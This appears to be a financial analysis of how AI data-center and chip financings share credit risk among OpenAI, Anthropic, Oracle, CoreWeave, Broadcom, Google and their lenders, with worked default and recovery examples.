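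Oracle's funding addresses the concern that it might run out of money before finishing the sites. That matters to OpenAI, which needs the capacity, and to landlords, whose rent usually starts when a building is ready. However, part of the money comes from suppliers that have agreed to wait for payment, so Oracle also has more creditors.

In June, Oracle said it expected to raise no more debt in 2026, but in November it sold bonds as part of a $20 billion sale of debt and shares. Oracle called that sale the "final capital raise", but a lender would have reason to treat this as a plan that could change again.

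The statement also does little to resolve doubts about OpenAI's ability to pay. Oracle expects free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, to turn positive in the first half of 2028 and to exceed $30 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2029. OpenAI's contract averages $60 billion a year. If OpenAI paid only half of that and Oracle could neither cut costs nor resell the capacity, Oracle would lose the $30 billion in free cash flow.

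### Where the risk has gone

Oracle's position between OpenAI and the landlords makes the landlords' lenders safer, but at a cost to Oracle's other creditors. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI has a 30 percent chance of default within five years. Oracle has a 2 percent chance if OpenAI pays and a 25 percent chance if it does not. Oracle's overall chance of default is then:

0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 25% = 8.9%

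A data center's lender would face a 30 percent chance of the tenant defaulting if the tenant were OpenAI, but 8.9 percent if it were Oracle. However, someone who bought an Oracle bond when the company's chance of default was 2 percent now also faces 8.9 percent, and may have received nothing for the extra risk. Brad Briner, the treasurer of North Carolina, which invests pension money for public employees, told Ranganathan that bondholders get the downside of Oracle's bet without much of the upside.

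In this example, Oracle survives in three out of four cases where OpenAI fails, and its shareholders bear the loss. The lenders' protection depends on that proportion. If OpenAI's failure gave Oracle a 60 percent chance of default instead of 25 percent, Oracle's overall chance of default would rise to 19.4 percent, and having Oracle sign the lease would remove only about a third of the risk to the landlords' lenders.

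## OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave, where the company in between is itself a risky borrower

CoreWeave buys AI chips, installs them mostly in data centers that it rents, and sells the computing power to a small number of large customers. Like Oracle, it stands between OpenAI and the landlords, but it has no large older business that could pay its debts if AI customers failed. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports that CoreWeave had third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion and net interest expense of $846 million, or 23 percent of revenue. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the company "a structurally challenged business".

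CoreWeave borrows much of its money through subsidiaries, and each subsidiary's loan depends on particular customers. Comparing the loans gives fairly direct evidence of how much lenders value a customer's credit.

### What OpenAI has ordered and how the contracts can end

OpenAI signed contracts with CoreWeave worth up to $11.9 billion in March 2025, $4 billion in May and $6.5 billion in September, for a total of up to $22.4 billion (CoreWeave 2025). With the first contract, CoreWeave also issued OpenAI $350 million of its own shares. According to CoreWeave's annual report, quoted in *Primary documents*, the $11.9 billion commitment ends in October 2030 and the $6.5 billion one in May 2031. On average, OpenAI would pay about $4 billion a year.

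CoreWeave's backlog has since grown to about $132.5 billion. OpenAI's $22.4 billion in contracts would be 17 percent of that if OpenAI had used none of it yet, so its real share is smaller. Microsoft was a much larger customer in 2025, supplying 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue.

CoreWeave describes 98 percent of its revenue as take-or-pay, but OpenAI owes money only for capacity that CoreWeave makes available. Under their May 2025 *Master Services Agreement*, OpenAI can stop paying if a power failure, a government order or another event outside CoreWeave's control interrupts the service. If the interruption lasts 30 days, OpenAI can cancel the affected order and recover any fees it prepaid for computing it did not receive. CoreWeave may already have spent that money on chips, in which case OpenAI would join its other creditors in seeking repayment.

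CoreWeave's customers paid in advance on 70 percent of this year's deals, and in November the company expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. OpenAI seems to have had much easier terms on at least one large order. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) contains a test that matches bills from months 1 to 3 with cash expected in months 13 to 15, "on a net 360 basis". This implies OpenAI has about 360 days to pay each bill. The document also mentions upfront payments, so the delay may not apply to the whole contract.

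Either company can end the agreement if the other becomes insolvent or fails to correct a serious breach in time. OpenAI must warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay its bills within the next four months. If CoreWeave ends the agreement because OpenAI has not paid, it must try to sell the servers or find another customer for them, and deduct the proceeds from what OpenAI owes. CoreWeave removed that amount from the public version, so outsiders cannot calculate how much OpenAI would owe after a default.

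### How a loan secured on chips works

In July 2025 CoreWeave raised $2.6 billion to buy equipment for OpenAI. It used a delayed-draw term loan, in which lenders promise a fixed sum and the borrower takes it in stages.

1. CoreWeave transfers the customer's order to a subsidiary that serves as the special purpose vehicle. (The OpenAI loan has two such subsidiaries as borrowers.)
2. As chips arrive, the parent company sells them to the subsidiary, which draws on the loan to pay for part of the cost. The parent funds the rest.
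3. The subsidiary pledges the chips and the customer contract to the lenders as collateral.
4. The customer's payments go into the subsidiary's own account. Lenders receive their interest and principal from it before the parent can take any profit.
5. If a serious breach gives either side the right to end the customer contract, a "cash trap" keeps all the remaining money in the account.

The subsidiary has made monthly repayments on the OpenAI loan since April 2026 and must repay it in full by August 2030. Lenders also require it to bill or receive at least 85 percent of the contract income in its financial model over each three-month period. From October 2027, it must also maintain a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.40.

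The first test would be a poor warning of a default by OpenAI. It counts amounts billed as well as cash received, so the subsidiary could pass it for a while after OpenAI stopped paying. The coverage test would show the missing cash, but the parent can use its own money to repair a failed test in up to three of every four months, so a loan could appear healthy while the parent was supporting it.

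The parent also needs a great deal of money for other purposes. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, calculates that CoreWeave's debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Only $8.0 billion of that was in the subsidiaries. The other $17.9 billion was the parent's debt or credit from equipment suppliers, and these creditors have no first claim on any customer's payments.

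### What a stronger customer is worth to lenders

The interest rate on these loans is SOFR, a benchmark for the cost of borrowing overnight, plus a margin. The table compares loans whose customers differ in credit quality.

| Date of loan | Customer | Size | Margin over SOFR | Rating | Final repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | $2.6 billion | 4.00 points | None announced | August 2030 |
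| March 2026 | Meta | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points | A3 / A (low) | March 2032 |
| May 2026 | Two customers below investment grade | $3.1 billion | 4.50 points | Ba2 / BB+ | About the end of 2031 |
| December 2026 | Meta | $4.35 billion | 3.00 points | Planned as investment grade | About the end of 2032 |

The terms of the March loan come from The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026). CoreWeave did not name the customer, but Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion back the loan. The December figures come from Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (2026).

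The OpenAI loan costs 1.75 points more than the first Meta loan. On $2.6 billion, that is $45.5 million a year.

Timing could explain much of this gap. An analyst told Fortune (2026) in April that lenders were less familiar with chip loans in 2025, and that CoreWeave's borrowing costs fell as lenders gained experience. In 2025 CoreWeave also paid 4.25 points on a $3 billion loan that relies on contracts reportedly with Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's credit is at least as strong as Meta's, so a strong customer did not guarantee a low rate that year.

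The March and May 2026 loans make a better comparison because they closed less than seven weeks apart. The gap between them is larger, at 2.25 points, and their ratings are five notches apart. CoreWeave describes the customers behind the May loan only as large and below investment grade. OpenAI and Anthropic may be among them. Anthropic signed a multibillion-dollar contract with CoreWeave in April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). The May loan therefore shows what lenders charge for weaker customers in general, rather than for OpenAI in particular as the July 2025 loan does.

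Some differences in the terms should have made the Meta loan more expensive. It runs longer than the others and finances up to 90 percent of the equipment's cost, the highest share on any of CoreWeave's chip loans. It is the only one without a guarantee from the parent company. Lenders still charged a lower margin on it, so the gap in margins may understate the value of Meta's credit.

Other differences are harder to judge, because the contracts vary in length, the chips may be of different generations, and some sites may be more likely to open late. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) describes an August loan with a margin of 5.50 points, one point more than in May. The loan lasts five years but its customer contracts average about three, so lenders also depend on customers that CoreWeave has yet to find. Market conditions also matter, since the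 margin on Meta's contracts rose by 0.75 points between March and December.

An investment-grade customer lowers CoreWeave's interest rate by an estimated 2 percentage points, give or take nearly a point. If lenders expect to lose 40 percent of a loan in a default, 2 points would compensate them for an extra 5 percent chance of default each year. The true difference in risk is probably smaller, as with other spreads.

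CoreWeave's bond yields support the same conclusion. Cape Fear Advisors reports that in late November CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 yielded 17.9 percent, while the company expected its next Meta chip loan to yield 7 to 7.5 percent. Meta's five-year notes paid 5.85 percent. The loan's expected yield is much closer to Meta's borrowing cost than to CoreWeave's, although CoreWeave has to run the equipment.

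### If OpenAI stopped paying in 2028

If OpenAI defaulted in March 2028, in the third year of the contract behind the July 2025 loan, the subsidiary would still owe an estimated $1.43 billion, down from $2.32 billion at the end of September 2026. CoreWeave has not published the repayment schedule, so this estimate assumes equal monthly payments of principal.

The subsidiary would have little time to find another customer. At an illustrative interest rate of 8 percent, it would owe its lenders about $59 million a month. The loan terms require it to hold $75 million in cash at that date, which would cover less than six weeks of payments. Moody's standard reserve would cover six months.

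If nobody rented the chips, lenders could sell them. If the loan covered 75 percent of the equipment's price, the share CoreWeave's lenders reportedly finance for OpenAI's contracts under another loan, the equipment would have cost about $3.5 billion.

| Resale price, as a share of original cost | Proceeds | Lenders' loss | Share of debt lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.73 billion | None | 0% |
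| 40% | $1.39 billion | $0.05 billion | 3% |
| 30% | $1.04 billion | $0.39 billion | 27% |
| 20% | $0.69 billion | $0.74 billion | 52% |

Lenders break even if two-year-old equipment sells for 41 percent of its original price. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* points out that a faster generation of chips replaces the last every two or three years, and that nobody yet knows what used chips are worth. It estimates that specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets. If several of their customers failed together, many lenders would be selling similar chips at once.

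The lenders would also have a claim on any money recovered from OpenAI's unpaid bills. If OpenAI does have 360 days to pay, it could owe the subsidiary for a year of computing power, perhaps $1 billion after running costs. A payment of 30 cents on the dollar would bring in $0.3 billion, enough to cover most of the loss if the chips sold for 30 percent of their cost. But lenders might wait years for a bankruptcy court to distribute the money.

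Renting out the chips again would be better for everyone if demand held up. At a coverage ratio of 1.40, the subsidiary could pay its lenders even if cash flow fell 29 percent. In November 2026, CoreWeave was charging more than $40 million per megawatt a year on short contracts, compared with $20 million to $25 million on four- or five-year contracts. At those prices, it could replace OpenAI at a profit. But if CoreWeave had to replace OpenAI, demand would probably be weak, as in the Oracle example, and the capacity that OpenAI rents from Oracle and others would come onto the market at the same time.

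Nvidia, which makes the chips, has promised to buy some of the unused capacity. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reports that the agreement requires Nvidia to buy whatever CoreWeave's customers leave unused through 2032. Spread evenly, $6.3 billion is a little under $1 billion a year, or about a quarter of what OpenAI pays. Several CoreWeave subsidiaries might have idle chips by then, so the lenders to this one could not count on receiving all of Nvidia's money.

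Nvidia has its own reasons to keep CoreWeave in business, since it sells it chips and bought $2 billion of its shares in January 2026, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. A collapse in demand for AI would hurt Nvidia's sales too, but Nvidia is a far stronger company than CoreWeave, so its promise should still be worth a lot in a moderate slump.

### Losses for the parent's bondholders and the landlords

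CoreWeave's bondholders would probably lose a larger share of their money than the subsidiary's lenders, because the bondholders have no claim on the chips until those lenders are repaid. CoreWeave also guarantees one of the two borrowers on the OpenAI loan, so it might have to cover part of any shortfall.

The guarantee itself would be a small problem for bondholders. In an invented example, the parent fails with $25 billion of unsecured debts and $10 billion to pay them, so creditors get 40 cents on the dollar. Adding $0.39 billion of claims from the guarantee would reduce that to 39.4 cents. If losing OpenAI's business also cut the value of the parent's assets to $7 billion, bondholders would get only 27.6 cents.

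The parent company, CoreWeave, might survive if OpenAI stopped paying, because OpenAI accounts for less than a fifth of the backlog and other customers would still be paying. But CoreWeave depends on frequent new borrowing. Its debt repayments due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion during the third quarter, and its forecast revenue for 2026 is only about $13 billion. In November it said it would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. Its 2031 notes traded near 74 cents on the dollar later that month, so investors already saw a serious risk of default.

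Landlords would lose nothing at first, because CoreWeave would still owe the rent. CoreWeave's leases run for 12 to 15 years, while its long customer contracts last four or five. A lease that began in early 2026 would have 10 to 13 years left when OpenAI defaulted.

If CoreWeave then went bankrupt, it could abandon sites it no longer needed. American bankruptcy law limits a landlord's claim for future rent to the greater of one year's rent or 15 percent of the remaining term, up to three years. On these leases the limit would be 1.5 to 2 years of rent, and at 40 cents on the dollar the landlord would collect less than 10 months of rent. The landlord would keep the building and its power connection, which might be valuable, but it would have to find a new tenant while its own lenders were still willing to wait.

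### The Lancaster financing

Lenders may already be refusing loans to data center landlords that depend on CoreWeave's credit. According to press reports in early 2026, lenders declined to finance a data center for the company in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. CoreWeave (2025) had described it as a project of up to $6 billion that would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 300.

The reports alone are weak evidence, since lenders turn down projects for many reasons, including the price and how much they have already lent to similar borrowers. But CoreWeave closed its $8.5 billion Meta loan that March, and the May loan for customers below investment grade attracted more lenders than CoreWeave needed. A chip loan lasts about as long as the customer's contract and gives lenders a direct claim on the payments. A building's lenders would depend on CoreWeave itself to pay rent for a decade after the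 first customers' contracts end, so they would take on the credit risk of a company whose bonds yield 17.9 percent.

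## Anthropic's leased Google chips and the debt that Broadcom supports

In June 2026, investors agreed to lend up to $34.5 billion for AI chips that Anthropic leases without a cloud company between it and the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' potential losses. A small part of the debt lacks this protection and carries its own interest rate, which makes the deal a good test of Van Nieuwerburgh's claim that the labs could not support large financings alone.

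### The loans and the lease

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google develops with Broadcom. A special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows money to buy more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays its lenders from the rent. The systems will go in data centers that Anthropic leases through the cloud company Fluidstack, and other lenders finance those buildings.

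The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone led the deal. An Apollo partner called it "the largest private financing ever executed" (Apollo, 2026). The debt has three tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Banks bought A1, and institutions such as Athene, Apollo's insurance business, bought A2, according to Li Jia (李佳) in *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, a Chinese article that relays the Financial Times. Apollo's structured finance business, Atlas SP Partners, owns the vehicle and put in $800 million of equity.

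If all of this money buys racks, the vehicle's leverage is 98 percent, compared with 90 percent at Hyperion. A fall of little more than 2 percent in the racks' value would wipe out the owner's equity. Chips normally lose far more than that in their first year of use, so the equity gives lenders almost no protection.

The timing of the loans gives the lenders some protection. According to Epoch AI, they release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. The stages average a little over $2 billion, and the vehicle should have drawn about $24 billion by summer 2027. If Anthropic failed after the fourth stage, lenders would have roughly a quarter of their money at risk and a quarter of the racks as collateral. A lender to a half-finished building is in a worse position, because the building may be worth little until someone completes it.

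### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic kept missing its rent, the vehicle would soon be unable to pay its lenders. Broadcom could then take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds of a sale would go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom would make up whatever they were still owed. Any remaining proceeds would go to the B lenders, and then to Atlas SP as the equity holder.

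Suppose Anthropic defaults when the vehicle owes $25 billion to the A lenders and $4.5 billion to the B lenders, and the racks sell for $12 billion. If the vehicle repaid the A debt in equal yearly payments, it would owe the A lenders about that much roughly a year after the last stage. The A lenders recover their full $25 billion, with $12 billion from the sale and $13 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders receive nothing. The table shows how the outcome changes with the sale price.

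| The racks sell for | Broadcom pays the A lenders | The B lenders recover |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $19 billion | Nothing |
| $12 billion | $13 billion | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| $27 billion | Nothing | $2 billion |
| $29.5 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |

The B lenders would recover money from a sale only if the racks sold for more than $25 billion, or about 71 percent of what they cost. That would be a high price for used chips just after one of their main users had failed. The most likely buyers are Google and the fairly small group of firms that already run their models on TPUs.

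In its quarterly report to regulators, Broadcom puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. The exposure rises as the racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays its rent. The $1 billion gap between this maximum and the $30 billion of A debt matters little, because even if the vehicle owed the full amount, the A lenders would lose principal only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion.

The B lenders would do much better if Broadcom took over the lease and paid the full rent, because the vehicle could then repay everyone. In the example, Broadcom would take on payments worth $29.5 billion instead of paying $13 billion after a sale. Taking over the lease would be cheaper only if Broadcom could earn more than $16.5 billion by renting the racks to someone else. It might earn that much if Anthropic had failed because of its own problems while demand for computing stayed strong. In a general slump,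 Broadcom would probably choose the sale, and the B lenders would lose everything.

Broadcom accepts this risk because the loans pay for its products. If it kept 40 cents of each dollar of sales as profit (an invented figure), it would earn $13.8 billion on sales of $34.5 billion, slightly more than it pays out in the example.

### What Broadcom's promise is worth to lenders

The B tranche pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because A2 investors have two advantages over B investors: Broadcom's promise and the first claim on the rent and the racks. Some of the gap must be due to the first claim, which A2 investors would have even without Broadcom's promise.

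The break-even formula for credit spreads can give a rough idea of how much. If a safe loan pays 4 percent, the B tranche has a spread of 4.5 points. If its lenders lose everything in a default, that spread covers a default rate of 4.5 percent a year. The A lenders face the same chance of default. Without Broadcom, a sale at $12 billion would cost them $13 billion of their $25 billion, or 52 percent. The spread they would need is:

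0.52 × 4.5 = 2.34 points, for an interest rate of 6.34 percent

On these assumptions, the first claim on the racks explains 2.16 points of the gap and Broadcom's promise explains only 0.59. If the racks sold for $6 billion, the A lenders would lose 76 percent without Broadcom's promise, and the promise would account for 1.67 points.

The true upper limit is a little higher than 2.75 points because, according to Li, the B notes sold for 98 to 99 cents on the dollar. A buyer who paid that and got the principal back after five years would earn 8.8 to 9.0 percent, or 3.0 to 3.3 points more than A2.

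A default rate of 4.5 percent a year also implies a 20 percent chance that Anthropic defaults within five years. Like other estimates based on loan spreads, this one is probably too high. It also dates from June, before Anthropic raised $117.6 billion. But the spread measures Anthropic's credit more directly than any other price in these financings.

In Chicago Booth's article on AI debt, the economist Stefan Hepp describes the senior notes as a claim on Broadcom's promise and the junior notes as a claim on chips. The rates mostly support this description, but A2's 5.75 percent rate is 1.34 points higher than the 4.41 percent effective rate on the five-year notes that Broadcom sold in January. Market rates may have moved between January and June, and A2 investors depend on a more complicated contract. Apollo led the deal and its own insurer was among the buyers, so A2's rate is weaker evidence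 of what independent investors would accept.

### The $63 billion deal and a possible one for OpenAI

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intended the June deal to be the first of many. In their joint announcement, they said the platform should support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for frontier labs (Broadcom, 2026). Quartz (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI among those labs and gives 2028 as the end date.

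In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a second financing for Anthropic, of $63 billion. Their announcement does not mention the AI XPV Platform, but the structure is very similar. A new special purpose vehicle will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom again supports an amount equal to the senior debt. Blackstone alone provides the committed part of the junior debt.

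The senior debt is about $43.5 billion, or 69 percent of the total, according to two unnamed sources in *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story published by KSL. That leaves $19.5 billion without Broadcom's support, more than four times as much as in June, and raises the unsupported share from 13 to 31 percent. Lenders may have become more willing to rely on Anthropic as its revenue grew, or Broadcom may have wanted to promise less. The interest rates on the junior debt would help distinguish these explanations, but the announcement omits them. It also omits how much of the junior debt Blackstone has committed to provide.

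OpenAI may get a similar deal. Scott (2026) reported in October that Broadcom was working to arrange more than $50 billion for a custom chip it is developing with OpenAI. If Broadcom supported 69 percent of $50 billion, the same share as in the second Anthropic deal, it would promise another $34.5 billion. Lenders may ask Broadcom to support a larger share, because OpenAI's credit is now weaker than Anthropic's.

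### How much Broadcom can support

The two Anthropic deals could together cost Broadcom up to $72.5 billion. Broadcom can comfortably afford the $13 billion payment in the example, which is about one quarter's free cash flow. Broadcom (2026) reported $13.7 billion for the three months to early August. At that rate, it would need 16 months to generate $72.5 billion. The two deals are also unlikely to reach their maximum exposure at the same time, since Broadcom's exposure under the June deal should be falling by the time all the later racks have arrived.

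Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports from Anthropic's filing that the loan, up to $42 billion in notes, can pay for about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of TPU capacity. The notes raise Broadcom's maximum exposure to Anthropic to $114.5 billion, or about two years of free cash flow. This total may be too high, because Broadcom can bring in a financing partner for the notes.

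The notes would give Anthropic little help in a crisis. Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults could make much of its lease payable at once and limit its ability to pay with the notes. Rijo adds that notes issued while Anthropic is in breach carry 13 percent interest instead of 9 percent. Anthropic has also placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, which protects Broadcom but leaves less for other creditors.

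Hepp warns that Broadcom's guarantee is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it. He compares Broadcom with the bond insurers of 2008, whose guarantees failed when many mortgages went bad together. Anthropic should be Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would lose those sales when it also had to pay the A lenders. In May, Broadcom had $128 billion of purchase commitments it could not cancel, mostly for inventory and almost all due in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years. If AI demand collapsed, it might have to pay for parts it could not sell.

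However, Broadcom has a large second business, which the bond insurers lacked. Before share-based pay and some other costs, its infrastructure software division made an operating profit of $5.6 billion in the quarter to early May, a rate of about $23 billion a year. That income would help Broadcom meet a guarantee payment even if chip sales fell sharply. Broadcom had $66.7 billion of debt in May, of which only about $7.9 billion falls due before its 2029 fiscal year.

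Hepp's comparison would fit much better if Broadcom kept making such promises. Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that its risk would rise if it made several such deals in a short period. The June deal cost about $34.5 billion for a little over 1 gigawatt. At that price, 20 gigawatts would need roughly $690 billion of debt, and supporting 69 percent of it would mean promises of $476 billion, almost nine years of Broadcom's current free cash flow. Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to double to about $230 billion in fiscal 2028, which would make the promises easier to bear, but much of that revenue depends on the same labs.

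### Whether Anthropic could have borrowed alone

Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the near-term limit on frontier computing, based on how much money Anthropic's projects attracted while the company was still small. By August, investors had committed nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's chips and buildings, under a plan it announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI expects later deals to be larger and cheaper as the labs' revenue grows and lenders see the first payments arrive.

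However, Broadcom supported 87 percent of the June debt. Only $4.5 billion relied on Anthropic's own credit and the racks, and it carried the highest interest rate in the deal. These terms fit Van Nieuwerburgh's claim quite well.

But it doesn't prove that lenders would have refused the other $30 billion without Broadcom. The B lenders accepted a position behind all the others. Even without Broadcom's support, the A tranche would have been safer than the B tranche, so lenders should have accepted a lower rate on it. If the whole $34.5 billion had cost 8.5 percent, the extra interest would have been about $0.9 billion a year, assuming a Treasury yield of 4 percent for A1. That is a little over 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so Anthropic could easily have paid it.

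Without Broadcom's support, the harder problem would have been finding enough lenders. The support gave both A tranches private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range, which opened them to investors that can hold only a limited amount of riskier debt. An investor willing to lend Anthropic $1 billion at 8.5 percent may be unable to lend another $7 billion at any rate. If the alternative to a supported loan was a much smaller one, Broadcom's support mattered more than the 2.75-point gap suggests.

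The October deal makes the strict version of Van Nieuwerburgh's claim harder to defend. If investors provide all $19.5 billion of the junior debt, more than enough to pay for two of the 200-megawatt campuses in his March draft, they will be relying on Anthropic's rent and the value of the chips for repayment. But they will still be lending alongside Broadcom, which has promised to cover the senior lenders and so has good reason to keep the racks in use. Neither deal shows what Anthropic could borrow with no strong company involved.

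Epoch AI's conclusion has held up so far, since Anthropic's second chip financing was almost twice the size of its first. But the evidence comes from one lab and from deals that closed, and projects that fail to find lenders often leave no public record. The conclusion also depends on suppliers continuing to offer guarantees. If Broadcom made no further commitments, then for the next $60 billion, either lenders would have to take on about three times as much unsupported debt as they did in October, or Anthropic would have to pay for more of the chips with its own cash.

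## Anthropic's data centers leased through Fluidstack with Google's support

Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic's leased chips. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and use them to serve Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. But the promise takes effect only once a building is ready, so until then the lenders depend on builders with much weaker credit than Google's.

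### The five projects

Epoch AI lists the sites, the sponsors behind them and their debts. The last column divides each project's debt by its capacity.

| Site | Sponsor | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.200 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.300 billion | $7.7 million |
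| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.250 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.700 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.183 billion | $10.6 million |

River Bend and Meridian Arc borrowed over 50 percent more per megawatt than the other three. Either their buildings cost more or their owners put in less of their own money. After a default, their lenders would need a higher sale price per megawatt to recover what they were owed.

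Google's support also varies by site. At Abernathy, in Texas, it covers $1.3 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, the same amount as the debt, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*. At Barber Lake, it covered $1.4 billion as of September 2025, according to Block Industry's *Google and TeraWulf Launch $3b Green Bitcoin and AI Venture*. The project has since borrowed more than that, though Google may have raised its support.

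Fluidstack will rent two of the projects, Abernathy and Meridian Arc, and also has a stake in the ventures building them. In July 2026, TeraWulf agreed to sell its 50.1 percent of Abernathy to a group led by Fluidstack, according to ICT Business' *Anthropic Signs $19 Billion US Data Center Deal with TeraWulf*. If Fluidstack ran out of money during construction, the projects could lose a builder and their future tenant at the same time. The two projects owe $7.0 billion, or 46 percent of the total.

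### How Lake Mariner works

TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, is building the Lake Mariner data centers in western New York. In October 2025 its subsidiary sold $3.2 billion of bonds at 7.75 percent interest. Fluidstack has committed to lease the buildings for ten years, with two optional five-year extensions, and starts paying rent on each building when it is complete. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for operating services. TeraWulf's project companies use Fluidstack's rent to pay the lenders.

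The rent should be about $670 million a year, leaving $565 million after operating costs, according to Quartr's *TeraWulf (WULF) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Interest on the bonds is $248 million a year. If TeraWulf repaid the bonds in equal yearly payments over ten years, it would owe about $472 million a year, and the debt service coverage ratio would be 1.20, slightly higher than Hyperion's.

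However, the bonds fall due in 2030, according to 智东西's Chinese article *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). Even on the ten-year repayment schedule, the project would owe about $2.2 billion after four years of rent. TeraWulf would then need new lenders to refinance that debt, with only about six years left on Fluidstack's leases.

Moody's rated the bonds Ba2 and Fitch rated them BB, both two notches below investment grade. These ratings fit Clifford Chance's finding that bonds stay below investment grade when a strong company's support has a cap or starts late. Investors still wanted more than $10 billion of the bonds, over three times the amount offered, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025).

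Google received warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) in return for its support. In August 2025, it backed $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations and got the right to buy 41 million TeraWulf shares for one cent each. Its support later grew to $3.2 billion, and its warrants grew to cover about 14 percent of TeraWulf, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*. TeraWulf had a market value of $5.84 billion in early November 2026, so a 14 percent stake would be worth about $0.8 billion, a quarter of the amount Google backs.

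### What Google has promised

TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) includes the agreement for the first two buildings. Google has to act if Fluidstack misses its rent or becomes insolvent. It has 30 days to verify the default and choose what to do:

- **Pay the missed rent and wait.** Google can do this only while Fluidstack is solvent. TeraWulf must try to recover the money from Fluidstack and pass it on to Google.
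- **Take over the lease.** Google pays the overdue rent and becomes the tenant.
- **Pay a termination fee.** The lease ends, and Google pays a sum directly into an account agreed with the lenders. In return it gets a share of the project company.

Google cannot choose to pay the fee during the first six years of a lease if the equipment in the building can draw at least half of the agreed power. It may pay the missed rent for a while, but it must eventually take over the lease if Fluidstack does not recover. This is the strongest part of Google's promise because it gives the lenders a very reliable tenant.

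The fee protects lenders less well because it is capped, and TeraWulf left the schedule of caps out of the public filing. If a building cost $1 billion, its lenders were still owed $700 million and the cap had fallen to $600 million, Google's payment would leave the lenders with $100 million to recover from the building. Google would get 60 percent of the project company, which is the fee divided by the development cost. TeraWulf would keep 40 percent of a building with no tenant and $100 million of remaining debt.

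Google also has the right to end a lease early after taking it over, but the filing omits the terms. That right may explain why TeraWulf values Google's support at $3.2 billion even though Fluidstack's rent over ten years comes to $6.7 billion.

Lenders could also lose Google's support through a mistake by TeraWulf. Google can cancel the agreement if the project company made a seriously false statement in it, such as that it owns the building free of undisclosed claims, and does not correct the problem within ten business days.

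The six-year limit matters most for the lenders who replace the bonds in 2030. If the leases begin around the end of 2026, Google can choose the fee from about the end of 2032, so the new lenders would have the stronger protection for only about two years.

### If a building opens late

TeraWulf is the first to bear the cost of a delay. Fluidstack's ten-year lease starts at completion, so a six-month delay would postpone the rent without reducing it, but TeraWulf would owe $124 million of interest in the meantime.

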